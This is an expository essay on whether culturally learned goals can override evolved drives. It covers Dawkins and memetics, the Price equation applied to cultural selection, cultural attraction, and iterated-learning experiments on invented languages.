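# Can learned goals override evolved drives? Culture, genes and motivation in humans, animals and artificial agents

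## What would it mean for a learned goal to override an evolved drive?

Humans, like other animals, inherit motives to eat, have sex, and avoid pain and danger. They also learn aims from experience and from other people, and some of these conflict with the inherited motives. People fast, take vows of celibacy, use contraception and starve themselves in protest. Such behaviour might mean that culture has given humans a source of motivation strong enough to override the one that evolved by natural selection, or that the evolved motives still drive the behaviour but are now directed at new objects. The same question arises for other animals that learn, and for artificial agents whose designers build in a measure of success and then let them learn.

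The best-known answer comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, in *Memes*, the final chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins described genes as replicators, which pass copies of themselves down the generations, and argued that bodies exist because they helped genes to do this. He suggested that ideas and practices, which he named memes, may be replicators too. The chapter ends: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich built a book, *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), on that sentence. He argued that humans can set their own goals even though they began as vehicles for copying genes.

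Dawkins's sentence can't be tested as it stands, because tyranny and rebellion are metaphors and genes have no wishes to defy. He came closer to something testable in a note to the 1989 edition, where he answered three critics, Steven Rose, Leon Kamin and Richard Lewontin, who had accused him of assuming a free will independent of biology. He replied that genes have a statistical influence on behaviour and that other influences can modify, override or reverse it. He pointed out that his critics' own sexual desires evolved, and that they presumably manage to curb them when they have to. He added that we already rebel "in a small way every time we use contraception".

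The reply answers the charge of dualism, but its two examples differ in kind. Someone who curbs a sexual desire acts against a motive, whereas a couple who use contraception have the sex they want and leave fewer descendants. Dawkins counts both as rebellion, and much of the later confusion comes from doing the same, because evidence that people can do one is not evidence that they can do the other.

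We therefore need to find out whether behaviour follows a learned goal or an inherited motive when the two conflict, for how long, and how much the behaviour reduces the number of descendants. With the words "alone on earth", Dawkins also compares humans with other species. He bases the comparison on conscious foresight, the human ability to imagine the future and plan for it, but the chapter offers no evidence that other animals fail where humans succeed.

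### Selection, fitness and drives

Natural selection occurs when organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their design, designs vary, and some of those differences affect how much the organisms reproduce. In the case of hunger, suppose that some distant ancestors looked for food sooner than others when their energy stores fell, and that this difference was partly heritable. If the early searchers starved less often and therefore left more offspring, the mechanism behind the early search became more common with each generation, until nearly everyone had it. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that a trait counts as an adaptation only if its advantage over the alternatives helped to bring it about, so a trait that merely happened to be present in the animals that bred most does not qualify.

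An evolved drive is an inherited motivational system, such as hunger, pain avoidance, fear or sexual desire, that pushes behaviour without any teaching. A learned goal is an aim, acquired from experience or from others, that guides an individual's behaviour over time. A learned goal overrides an evolved drive when the individual acts on the goal while the opposing drive is active.

That last definition doesn't mention offspring. They come under genetic fitness, which is the number of gene copies an individual leaves to later generations, relative to others. Biologists often apply the word "fitness" to designs rather than individuals. Symons cites the biologist Alan Grafen, who defines it as the number of offspring that a given design of animal produces on average. By that definition, a man killed by lightning before he has children may still have a fit design. But the individual measure is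 more useful for judging how much a vow or a hunger strike reduces fitness, as long as it counts the copies a person could expect to leave rather than the number they happen to leave.

The count also has to include effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, because relatives share many of the same genes. This total is called inclusive fitness. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a full sibling's child carries a quarter on average. A man who forgoes two children therefore loses the equivalent of 2 × ½ = 1 copy of his genome. If his sacrifice lets his full siblings raise four children whom they would not otherwise have raised, he gains 4 × ¼ = 1 copy, which offsets the loss.

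### What a drive seeks and why selection favoured it

Sexual desire makes an animal seek sex. Selection favoured it because, in ancestral conditions, sex led to offspring. An animal can want sex without any notion of offspring, and most animals presumably do. The same is true of other drives. Hunger makes an animal seek food, and fear makes it seek safety. These drives exist because they led to more descendants, but the animal isn't seeking descendants.

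Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace the confusion of evolution's "goal" with the organism's to the way people explain one another's behaviour by purposes, which leads them to talk of evolution as having a goal too. Some psychological mechanisms do contain literal goals, in that the brain represents some state of the world and regulates behaviour until that state comes about. Evolution also contains feedback, so it superficially resembles these mechanisms, and people can easily come to believe that its "goal", the spread of genes, is also the organism's. The *Adaptation executors* page of the LessWrong Wiki, a community encyclopedia, opens with another line from Tooby and Cosmides, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". The page gives the example that if taste buds tracked fitness, people on a diet with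 too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

A drive can respond only to cues that the senses and the body register, and those cues predicted reproduction in past environments. When the environment changes, the drive keeps responding to the same cues. Symons gives the example of the taste for sugar, which is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now. His more striking example is smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, which clearly harmed their health. The anthropologist Robert Bailey, whose fieldwork Symons draws on, knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a twelve-hour supply. Men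 who smoked had fewer possessions, and men with more possessions were more likely to obtain wives.

Smoking may have reduced the number of children these men had, though this is an inference from two correlations, and Symons gives no count of smokers' offspring. If it did, no principle or ideal overrode an inherited motive. The men smoked because they craved drugs that act on brain chemistry selection shaped for other purposes. Low fitness is therefore poor evidence of an override, because it can also result from following a drive in surroundings unlike those in which it evolved.

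Not everyone accepted the separation. Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against researchers who explained behaviour by its present contribution to fitness. One of them, Robin Dunbar, suggested that the variety of animal social strategies might all express one deep rule such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". If people had a general motive to maximize descendants, every deliberate choice to have fewer would go against an evolved drive, and the question about motives would become the same as the question about fitness. But Dunbar may not have meant a motive. In a passage that Symons quotes, he describes his subject as the genetic consequences of behaviour and denies that this implies anything about how genes control it. As a claim about motives, the rule also explains the Efe smokers poorly. A list of particular drives, each tied to its own cues, fits them better. That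 list might well include a wish for children or a fondness for infants, but neither is a wish for as many descendants as possible.

### Four cases

With the two questions apart, familiar examples of "defying our genes" fall in different places.

| Case | Does the person resist an evolved drive? | Does genetic fitness fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception | No: it leaves sexual desire satisfied | Yes, where it means fewer surviving children |
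| Hunger strike | Yes: hunger, and later pain and fear | Survival is at risk, and fitness with it |
| Monk whose brothers may gain | Yes: sexual desire | Disputed: it depends on whether relatives have more children as a result |
| One-day fast | Yes: hunger | No: a healthy adult loses nothing that matters |

Contraception may have changed human reproduction more than anything else people have done, yet it doesn't require them to resist sexual desire. A one-day fast does override a drive, hunger, in a small way, but it has no effect on the next generation. We would therefore underestimate the power of culture if we measured it only by birth rates, which miss the fast, or only by willpower, which misses contraception.

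The fitness column is hard to judge because it depends on whose number of children we use for comparison. Symons illustrates the problem with fever. Even if fever helps a mammal fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may leave the fewest offspring because they were the sickest to begin with, and a simple count would wrongly suggest that fever does harm. Monks and hunger strikers raise the same problem. Men who enter monasteries may differ from their neighbours in wealth, health or marriage prospects, and political prisoners are not a random sample of adults. The right comparison is with the number of children the same person would have had if he had acted otherwise. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from people in similar circumstances, and much of the dispute over celibacy is about whether they have estimated it well.

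### Four tests for an override

The drive column needs care as well, since a person who refuses food is not always resisting hunger for the sake of something learned. A true override has to pass four tests:

1. The individual learned the goal.
2. The opposing drive was active at the time.
3. Behaviour followed the goal.
4. No other evolved drive explains the result.

For a goal to count as learned, its content must have come from experience or from other people, so that someone with a different upbringing would lack it. Genes still play a part, because, as Symons says, every feature of an organism comes from an interaction between genes and environment. Pregnancy sickness shows why the definition has to specify where the content came from. Women in the first months of pregnancy often refuse food, sometimes when they badly need it. Margie Profet, whose argument Symons reports, proposed that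 the nausea is an adaptation that keeps plant and bacterial toxins from the embryo while its organs form. Symons says it is an open question whether the nausea is universal. If Profet was right, women refuse food because one evolved system restrains another, not because of anything they learned.

A learned goal overrides a drive only if the drive is active at the time. A guest who turns down dessert on a full stomach has not overridden hunger. Martyrs are a harder case. Dawkins writes that faith can make people willing to die, and he borrows Keith Henson's word "memeoids" for those whose own survival has ceased to matter to them. He also asserts, without measurements to support it, that faith protects them even against fear if they honestly believe that death will take them straight to heaven. If this is true of some martyrs, their belief removed the fear before they acted, so there was none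 left to override. A martyr who is terrified and goes ahead does override fear, although both deaths look the same from outside and have the same effect on the number of descendants.

We can mostly establish whether behaviour followed the goal by checking the behaviour itself. Vows and intentions don't show that people acted on them, and people who report their own fasting or chastity have reasons to exaggerate.

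The last test is the most difficult. Dawkins describes the threat of hell fire as a highly effective way to enforce religious observance. A believer who stays chaste because he dreads burning learned about hell from other people, and his sexual desire may be as strong as ever. But he restrains it out of fear of pain, which is as old as sexual desire. His learned belief determines which of two evolved drives prevails. Social approval and the hope of status can have the same effect.

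Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that learning could never create motivation from nothing. They start from David Hume's observation that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". The senses provide facts about an object but not its value to the perceiver. For example, the same man may be one woman's husband and another's father, and so have a different value to each. A learning system that starts with no preferences therefore has nothing to build them from. They conclude that there must be an "irreducible core set" of evolved valuations, which experience extends, for instance when a step towards something already valued takes on value of its own.

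The fourth test is more useful if it asks whether, at the moment of action, the behaviour would continue without an audience, punishment or reward. Someone who keeps a fast when nobody could know, and who expects no penalty for breaking it, has a better claim to an override than someone who keeps it in front of the congregation. The test is imperfect, because people imagine audiences even when they are alone, and a god may be one. But a goal can either pass or fail it. If the test instead ruled out any goal with an evolved valuation in its history, and the argument for a core set is right, no goal could ever pass and there would be no point in collecting evidence. Even if that argument is right, it does not show that a goal which needed an evolved valuation to get started still needs one forty years later.

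### Restraint and lasting change

"Overcoming" an appetite can mean restraint, in which a person still wants the food but does not eat it, or a lasting change in the desire itself. Someone who has just given up meat on principle may smell bacon and have to leave the room to resist it, while a vegetarian of thirty years may find the smell revolting and have nothing to resist.

This creates a problem for the definition, because the more completely a learned goal reshapes what a person wants, the less opposition remains and the less the resulting behaviour counts as an override. Yet learning has arguably had a larger effect on the thirty-year vegetarian than on the beginner, though it may have worked by turning one inherited response (disgust) against another (appetite), in which case the fourth test applies again. It makes sense to treat restraint and a lasting change in desire as separate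 findings that need different evidence. Evidence of restraint should include continued craving, effort, and lapses when attention slips or the rule is relaxed. After a lasting change, the craving should be weak or absent, and should stay that way when the person is free to indulge it.

How long a behaviour lasts does not show whether someone has lost a drive or is still resisting it. A monk who has kept his vow of celibacy for fifty years may have stopped wanting sex at thirty, or he may have wanted it and refused throughout, and the monastery's records would look the same in either case.

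## Does culture evolve by selection?

A monk takes a vow of celibacy because other people taught him to value it, as others had taught them. Monastic rules, like songs and recipes, outlast the people who keep them and change gradually over generations. Species also persist and change gradually, and natural selection explains much of this. If selection also acts on culture, practices could accumulate features that help them spread, whether or not those features suit the drives of the people who adopt them. Cultural selection would then shape human goals, alongside the natural selection that shaped human bodies.

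### The conditions for selection

In any population, evolution by selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in success that result from the variation. None of these conditions requires genes. Brown (2026) reports in *Not selfish — and not really genes* that the philosopher David Hull saw copying and winnowing as roles that things quite unlike genes could fill. Culture could therefore evolve by selection even if it contained nothing gene-like.

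Culture varies. People sing the same song and cook the same dish in different ways. They also vary things on purpose, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, and some critics think this difference means culture can't evolve by selection. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, replies that selection can act on variation from any source. Her logic is right, but deliberate changes do affect how much of an improvement selection explains. If a potter sets out to make a better pot and succeeds, the improvement exists before anyone chooses between the new pot and the old one.

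Differences in success are just as clear, since some tunes reach millions of people and most reach hardly anyone. Inheritance is harder to establish. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, begins with a case that seems to support it. A woman of Japanese descent who grows up in California acquires Californian English, while her cousin in Japan acquires Japanese. Genes can't explain the difference, and both languages have features that persist across many lifetimes. But Nettle argues that influence counts as inheritance only if it runs one way, from ancestor to descendant, and if it is possible to say who influenced whom, and how strongly.

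The sounds of a first language come close to meeting these requirements, because children acquire them early, without debate, and may change them little afterwards. Nettle contrasts this with two researchers working on a theory. One suggests an idea, the other drafts a paper, the first reads the draft and sees a flaw, and the second changes her next talk. Each has influenced the other several times, so neither is the other's cultural ancestor. Cultural fitness is the number of people who come to hold an idea because a given person holds it, and it has no clear value for either researcher.

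Researchers can try to avoid this problem by treating performances of a song, instead of singers, as the units that inherit. A later performance can't influence an earlier one, so influence again runs in only one direction. But if each performance draws on hundreds of earlier ones, as well as on films and street noise, the family tree becomes useless. Nettle cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all. Changing the unit also makes people the environment in which songs evolve, so it is no longer true that each person has two inheritances, one genetic and one cultural.

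So culture meets the inheritance condition better in some domains than in others, and probably better in pronunciation than in political opinion. Sperber and Claidière (2008) similarly argue in *Defining and explaining culture* that no boundary separates individual from cultural information, and that ideas and practices are cultural to varying degrees.

### Memes as a second replicator

Dawkins went further than the three conditions require when he proposed that memes are replicators. He shortened the word from "mimeme", from the Greek for an imitated thing, to make it sound like "gene". His examples included tunes, catchphrases, clothing fashions and ways of making pots. Blackmore argues that critics who attack the comparison with genes have missed his purpose, which was to illustrate the general principle that evolution follows wherever information is passed on with variation and selection.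 Genes, in her account, are the first known instance of this principle.

Blackmore has made the fullest case for this view. She defines a meme as whatever people imitate, including words, stories and bicycle designs, so she thinks memes clearly exist and the open question is whether it helps to treat them as replicators. She argues that it does, because at some point in human evolution our ancestors began to imitate accurately enough for each person to copy the previous person's version, which allowed improvements to accumulate. From then on, she argues, a practice could become common simply because people readily imitated it. They might do so because it helped them, but also for other reasons.

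Blackmore concludes in *Memetics does provide a useful way* that language, music and technology are "parasites, often turned symbiotic, that evolved for their own sake". "For their own sake" means that features which help a practice spread will become common even if they benefit neither people nor their genes, not that practices have wishes. Blackmore contrasts this with the theory of gene–culture coevolution, in which the capacity for culture evolved because it helped humans survive and reproduce.

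Her best historical example is the persecution of witches, in which courts executed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry examined the largest hunts, around the German city of Trier, and found that the persecutors did not profit, the trials were slow and expensive, and whole communities suffered. They concluded that the idea of witchcraft, with its pacts with the Devil and night flights to Sabbats, had come to look designed for spreading although nobody had designed it. Their evidence counts against the theory that the hunts served someone's interests, but it is weaker evidence for selection. Frightened people might have changed the accusations in the same direction each time they retold them, which would also produce a lurid and durable belief without any competition between rival versions.

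Blackmore also answers the objection that people copy badly. Early memes, she says, were copied from one performance to the next, so any mistake could be passed on. Printing and recording changed this. A factory makes discs of a film from a master, so a scratch on one disc doesn't appear on the others, much as a parent's injury doesn't appear in the child. Texts and recordings are therefore copied in something close to the way genes are, but this explains little about how people acquire a moral conviction from reading a text.

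### Why memetics declined

Memetics, the proposed science of memes, attracted attention but produced few findings. Whiten (2001), a researcher on animal culture, titled his review of the field *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*. The *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005 and published only 41 original studies, according to *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020). It closed for lack of good submissions. In a 2005 lecture, *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore herself asked why no thriving science had appeared nearly thirty years after Dawkins coined the word "meme".

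In the journal's final issue, Bruce Edmonds, one of its editors, separated a broad approach to memetics from a narrow one, as New Savanna's *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) recounts. The broad approach builds evolutionary models of communication and other social behaviour without needing an analogy with genes. The narrow approach depends on a close analogy, and Edmonds judged that only this one had failed. He thought much of it merely described familiar things in new words. Calling a popular song a successful meme, for example, does not explain why people sing it. He also accused memeticists of overambition for trying to explain religion or consciousness before they had detailed causal models or any evidence.

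Edmonds (2002) had earlier proposed ways to show that memetics was useful. One was a study of legal phrases. Lawyers reuse the exact wording that has succeeded in court because any change might invite a new interpretation. Researchers could therefore trace lineages of phrases and see whether the successful ones spread. He also asked for a theory of when a memetic model is more appropriate than one in which people choose what serves their interests. Both proposals were good. Legal phrases offer accurate copying, a record of descent and a measure of success, a combination that most of culture lacks.

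One part of Edmonds's 2005 case was weak. He plotted mentions of memetics in Google Scholar, which peaked in 2001 and then dropped steeply. Tyler, a defender of memetics, repeated the search in November 2008 and found that mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He argued that the drop had appeared because Google Scholar had not yet indexed the most recent papers. This looks like a fair correction to the graph, but it doesn't answer the charge of redescription, since researchers can use a word in more papers without it helping them discover anything.

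Chvaja compares memetics with gene–culture coevolution, which began in the same decade and later flourished. He argues that memeticists inherited from Dawkins the belief that selection needs discrete units, so they focused on what memes are and where they exist. Some placed memes in the brain and others outside it, and there were disagreements within each camp. Researchers in gene–culture coevolution left such questions open and built models of when learning from others is beneficial, which other scientists could then test. In 2019 Blackmore wondered on her website whether memetics differs at all from conventional theories of cultural evolution, and wrote that if it didn't, she might as well give up on it.

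The decline of memetics therefore doesn't settle whether culture evolves by selection. Selection could shape culture without memes if some cultural variants spread more than others and learners resemble the people they learn from.

### Separating selection from change in transmission

A culture can change because people choose some variants over others, or because people alter what they learn as they learn it. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates these two sources of change in any population. To apply it to culture, we measure some feature of each teacher's version of a practice, count that teacher's learners, and then measure the same feature in the learners' versions. The change in the average has two parts. One arises because some teachers have more learners than others, and the other because learners' versions differ from their teachers'. In the form that Henrich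 and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use, with z for the feature:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is a teacher's number of learners, or cultural fitness, and w̄ is the average number. On the left, Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from teachers to learners. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if teachers with a high z tend to have more learners, negative if they tend to have fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated. The last term measures transformation during transmission. In it, Δz is the difference between a learner's version and the teacher's, and E is an average over teachers. Multiplying by w gives more weight to teachers with more learners, because their learners make up more of the next generation.

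Suppose two versions of a story, 10 and 20 minutes long, are equally common in a village. Each teller of the short version reaches three listeners, while each teller of the long version reaches one, and every retelling is 2 minutes shorter than the version the listener heard. The mean length starts at 15 minutes. Each pair of tellers, one of each kind, has four listeners, who go on to tell versions lasting 8, 8, 8 and 18 minutes. The new mean is 42 ÷ 4 = 10.5 minutes, a fall of 4.5 minutes.

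The average teller has w̄ = 2 hearers. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

Cov(w, z) = (3 × 10 + 1 × 20) ÷ 2 − 2 × 15 = 25 − 30 = −5

The transformation term is:

E(w Δz) = (3 × (−2) + 1 × (−2)) ÷ 2 = −4

Dividing both by w̄ gives −2.5 and −2, so selection accounts for 2.5 minutes of the fall and transformation for 2. As a check, if the hearers had repeated the tale perfectly, the mean would have fallen only to 12.5.

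If the tellers reach the same audiences in a second round, the mean falls from 10.5 to 7 minutes. Selection now accounts for only 1.5 minutes of the fall, while transformation still accounts for 2. Selection has weakened because three quarters of the tellers now have the short version, which leaves less variation to select from. Forgetting doesn't depend on variation, so the tale would still get shorter in a village where everyone told the same version.

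The two terms can also have opposite signs. If, from the same starting point, the long version draws three hearers and the short one draws one, but each retelling loses 3 minutes, then selection adds 2.5 minutes to the mean, forgetting removes 3, and the mean falls to 14.5. A historian who saw only that the tale was getting shorter might conclude that audiences liked short tales, when they preferred long ones.

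Nettle shows that such a mistake could last for many generations. He simulated three populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before. The songs varied in how hard it was to predict the next note, and predictable songs were easier to learn. In the first population, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who reproduced what they heard without consistent bias. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes and filled in obvious ones. In the third, singers with complicated songs had prestige and attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs enough to outweigh this preference. The average song became simpler at nearly the same rate in all three populations.

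Songs that fit human memory might therefore have arisen through selection, without it, or in spite of it. Biologists can usually infer selection from a steady trend towards useful design because genetic copying has no general tendency to introduce useful changes. The transformation term is therefore close to zero. Cultural copying is different because human memory and judgement push changes in particular directions. Researchers can use the equation to tell the cases apart only if they know who learned from whom, which historical records seldom show. The equation is also an identity, true of any population by arithmetic alone, and it doesn't predict the next generation.

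### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that people copy ideas in the way meme theory requires. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, Sperber (2000) argues that one item can lead to another very similar item without the second inheriting its form from the first. Blackmore describes Sperber's example, in which a random scribble and a slightly crooked five-pointed star each pass along a line of people who try to reproduce them. The scribble degenerates as errors pile up, but the star stays a star because each person recognises it and draws one the way they already know how. The original's crooked arm doesn't survive, since nobody tries to preserve it.

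Sperber takes this to show that the drawing triggers knowledge people already have. Dawkins, who had called the star "self-normalizing" in 1999, thinks instead that familiarity with the shape makes transmission more accurate. Both are partly right. The category of star persists reliably enough to keep a tradition of stars going. But selection requires differences between versions to persist, so that the ones people favour can spread, and each learner removes those differences. People also probably learned what a star looks like from other people, so the shared knowledge they use to reconstruct it may itself be cultural.

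When many people change what they learn in similar ways as they reconstruct it, the culture shifts in that direction. This is cultural attraction, and the form people tend towards is an attractor. Sperber accepts that culture evolves, and he presents his own account, an "epidemiology of representations", as another evolutionary approach inspired by Darwin. But he objects to treating copying and selection as the main explanation.

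Laboratory transmission chains provide the best evidence for attraction. The first participant hears a story, for example, and retells it after a short delay, and the next participant hears that version. Every participant has exactly one successor, so fitness is equal by design, the covariance is zero, and any steady trend must come from transformation. In his review of this work, Nettle reports that the changes run in consistent directions and are so large that the result often bears little relation to the original after a few steps. Chains have produced rhythmic patterns found in musical traditions around the world, conventions of verse metre, simpler accounts of cause and effect, and grammatical regularities in artificial languages.

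These experiments show that a tradition can acquire orderly features without selection, but they can't show that selection has little effect outside the laboratory, because their design excludes it. In one experiment that did include selection, members of the public chose among computer-generated tunes. No one had to remember or perform the tunes, yet they still moved towards features common in human music. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas measured both selection and transformation using urban legends. Participants favoured disgusting material both when they chose which stories to read and when they retold a story they had been given, so the two processes had similar effects.

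### Evolution without exact copying

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd accepted that Sperber might be right about the psychology in many cultural domains. But they disputed the inference, made by Sperber and others including Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, that strong attractors would swamp selection. Henrich and Boyd tested this claim about populations with three mathematical models.

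In the first model, each person holds a belief that can take any value between 0 and 1. For example, 0 could stand for the belief that the moon is a being with thoughts and moods, and 1 for the belief that it is a lump of rock. Mixtures are possible, such as a moon that obeys physics on some days and has moods on others, but people find them hard to hold in mind. A learner who observes someone with a mixed belief therefore infers one closer to 0 or to 1. People are also slightly more likely to learn from those whose beliefs have higher values, perhaps because such people are more successful.

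In one simulation, Henrich and Boyd gave 200 people beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Beliefs below 0.6 moved towards 0 and those above it towards 1, and each act of learning halved the distance. Someone at 1 was only 5 per cent more likely to be copied than someone at 0. Attraction was thus much stronger than selection, and it favoured 0 because about 60 per cent of the population began on that side, but the population still ended up at 1.

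Attraction soon stops having any effect in this model, because once everyone is close to 0 or 1, learners copy those values almost exactly. The only remaining force is the small advantage of 1 over 0. With these numbers, people cover about 97 per cent of the distance to their attractor in five rounds, but the belief at 1 takes about 70 rounds to grow from 40 to 95 per cent of the population. An observer who watched only the early rounds would see almost nothing but attraction, even though selection decides the final result. Short transmission chains could mislead us in the same way, even if they allowed for selection.

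The model needs at least two attractors, because if everyone rebuilds an idea in the same form, there are no variants for selection to act on. It also leaves part of Sperber's argument intact, since transformation may create the variants and selection may then determine which of them spreads. Henrich and Boyd's other example is sharecropping in Illinois, where almost all contracts either split the crop equally or give the landowner two shares for each one the farmer gets. Selection might explain why one contract displaced the other, but not why both use simple whole numbers, which Henrich and Boyd suggest are easier to understand and remember.

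The second model concerns inaccurate copying. Henrich and Boyd show that a population can preserve its traditions even when individuals often make mistakes. One way this can happen is that learners follow the majority. Suppose a learner hears five people who hold the same version of an idea, misunderstands each of them one time in five, and adopts whatever most of them seem to say. If the mistakes are independent, she ends up with the wrong version only about 6 per cent of the time. Following the majority doesn't correct the mistakes when people all rebuild the idea in the same direction, because those mistakes are not independent.

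In the third model, learners lose part of what they observe and fill in a good deal themselves, yet skills can still improve over the generations under conditions that Henrich and Boyd consider plausible. The Price equation can be used to calculate the change. If apprentices' work is on average 2 points worse than their masters', but they choose masters whose work is 3 points better than average, the standard rises by 1 point each generation. If they choose at random, it falls by 2. Selection can therefore build up a complex skill despite bad copying, as long as it is strong enough to outweigh the copying losses.

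### How much does selection explain?

Nettle suspects that transformation accounts for most of the design in culture. The chain experiments support him when good design means being easy to learn, remember or repeat. Each learner moves a practice towards a form that suits the human mind, so a long line of learners will reach that form without choosing between teachers. Other designs require more than any single learner would supply, such as a craft with steps that are hard to master and whose purpose few people understand. Forgetting and guesswork tend to degrade such a craft, but learning from the best practitioners or deliberate correction by experts can preserve the improvements.

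*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* (Chisausky, Daras and colleagues, 2025) simulates the reconstruction that most earlier models left out. Each simulated individual inherits a small neural network, a set of adjustable connections, which predicts the quality of food from a cue such as colour or smell. The individual spends the first part of its life learning and the rest feeding. When it learns from another, it adjusts some of its own connections in response to an error in its prediction, rather than copying the other's network, so two learners can draw different conclusions from the same lesson. Individuals that collect better food have more offspring, which inherit the network their parent was born with and its learning habits, but not what it learned.

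The simulations compared two ways of learning from an older demonstrator. Under guidance, the demonstrator picks out a food and the learner discovers its true quality. Under instruction, the learner hears only the demonstrator's opinion of the food. When the environment changed at a moderate rate, guidance readily evolved in combination with individual learning. Instruction disappeared unless the order of learning could also evolve. It then survived in some runs, almost always followed by individual learning. Learners needed to check what they had heard against their own experience, because the demonstrator's opinion could be wrong or out of date.

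These results show that social learning can be useful, and can evolve, without direct copying. They also count against the assumption that modellers can ignore the details of learning, because guidance and instruction had such different results. But the model doesn't measure how much of a tradition's design comes from selection. Chisausky and colleagues say their task doesn't suit the study of cumulative culture, because every individual can learn it almost completely. Letting learners favour successful demonstrators made little difference for the same reason. Everyone knew about the same amount, so selection had little variation to act on, as in the village where most people already told the short tale.

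The model does support another part of Nettle's argument. Networks that had evolved for many generations learned much better than random ones, so earlier genetic selection had improved how individuals rebuilt what they learned. Nettle suggests that human minds have a similar history, and that our inherited leanings pull culture towards practices that suited our ancestors and make us resist outlandish ones. If so, an ideal that demands hunger or chastity is harder to pass on unchanged than a catchy tune. Each generation of learners will tend to soften it, perhaps by adding exceptions. It will stay strict only if the strictest people attract enough followers to offset the softening, or if a written rule and a watchful community prevent it.

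No one has yet measured the two terms for such an ideal. To do so, researchers would have to record how strict each teacher was, who learned from him and how strict those learners became. The evidence so far supports the claim that selection acts on some parts of culture, and that it probably matters most where people keep distinct alternatives or struggle to master what their teachers can do. But a belief's durability alone is not enough to conclude that it outcompeted other beliefs.

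## Does language evolve by selection?

Language is one of the best places to look for selection acting on something people learn. Its changes have left a much better record than changes in monastic ideals. Many words have a direct alternative, such as "snuck" for "sneaked", and centuries of dated texts show how often writers chose each. Researchers can also invent a small language, teach it to volunteers and watch it change. Language also matters to the rest of culture, because people could hardly pass on a vow or a rule of fasting without it.

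### Two roles for language

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted language among the few major transitions in the history of life. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) explain in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* that they did so because language lets people pass on an unlimited range of information through culture. A species with 20 fixed calls can pass on only 20 messages, whereas a language with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs allows 100 million sentences of the form "dogs chase cats" (1,000 × 100 × 1,000), and speakers can always make a longer one. They can also teach a rule for a situation that neither teacher nor pupil has seen.

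Kirby and colleagues add that a sentence, besides carrying a message, serves as a sample of the language, from which a child can work out how that language builds sentences. The child's own sentences later serve as samples for others. Words and rules thus pass from person to person and may change at each step, and some may spread and displace others. The two roles are separate, since a doctrine can stay the same while the language that carries it changes.

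### An invented language passed down a chain

Kirby and colleagues made 27 pictures to study the second process. Each showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. They gave each picture a random label of two to four syllables and told participants that the labels were from an alien language.

The first participant studied 14 of the labelled pictures and then typed a label for all 27, including the 13 unseen ones. Those 27 answers became the language for the next participant, who again studied about half of it, and so on through ten people. The experimenters ran four such chains. Participants didn't know that they were learning from another person's answers, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures.

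At first, people could only guess the labels for unseen pictures, because a random label for a blue square gives no clue to the label for a red one. The experimenters measured error by how much each person's labels differed from the previous person's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Error fell by an average of 0.75 between the first and last generations. The labels also became systematic. By the eighth generation of one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge", everything that spiralled was "poi", and the labels for bouncing objects depended on shape. Towards the end of some chains, people reproduced all 27 labels perfectly after studying only 14.

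However, the languages had become easy to learn partly by losing words, which limited what their speakers could say. The chains began with 27 different labels and ended with between two and five.

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues therefore added a pressure against ambiguity. If a label stood for several pictures in the training set, they kept one of those pictures at random and removed the rest. These chains ended with between 12 and 23 different labels. Error still fell, by 0.43 on average, and structure still increased, but it was of a different kind. In one chain, the labels came to consist of three parts, for colour, shape and motion, with a single exception. With three possible parts for each of these features, a person can name all 27 pictures without ambiguity by memorising nine parts.

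Participants in both experiments had the same task, and those in the second couldn't know that ambiguous labels were being removed. Neither their native language nor a wish to design a good code explains why the two sets of chains differed. Languages lost distinctions when they only had to be easy to learn, but developed the kind of structure human languages have when they also had to keep meanings apart. However, the experimenters imposed this second requirement by a rule, whereas in real life it would come from listeners misunderstanding. The participants were also adults who already spoke a language built from meaningful parts, which may have made such patterns easier to learn.

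Memory limits can produce some structure even in sequences that have no meaning. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, asked people to recall meaningless sequences and gave each person's answers to the next person to recall. The sequences came to share reusable chunks, as words and phrases do. Even weak individual biases can have such effects. A review, *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, describes chains in which unpredictable variation disappeared although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

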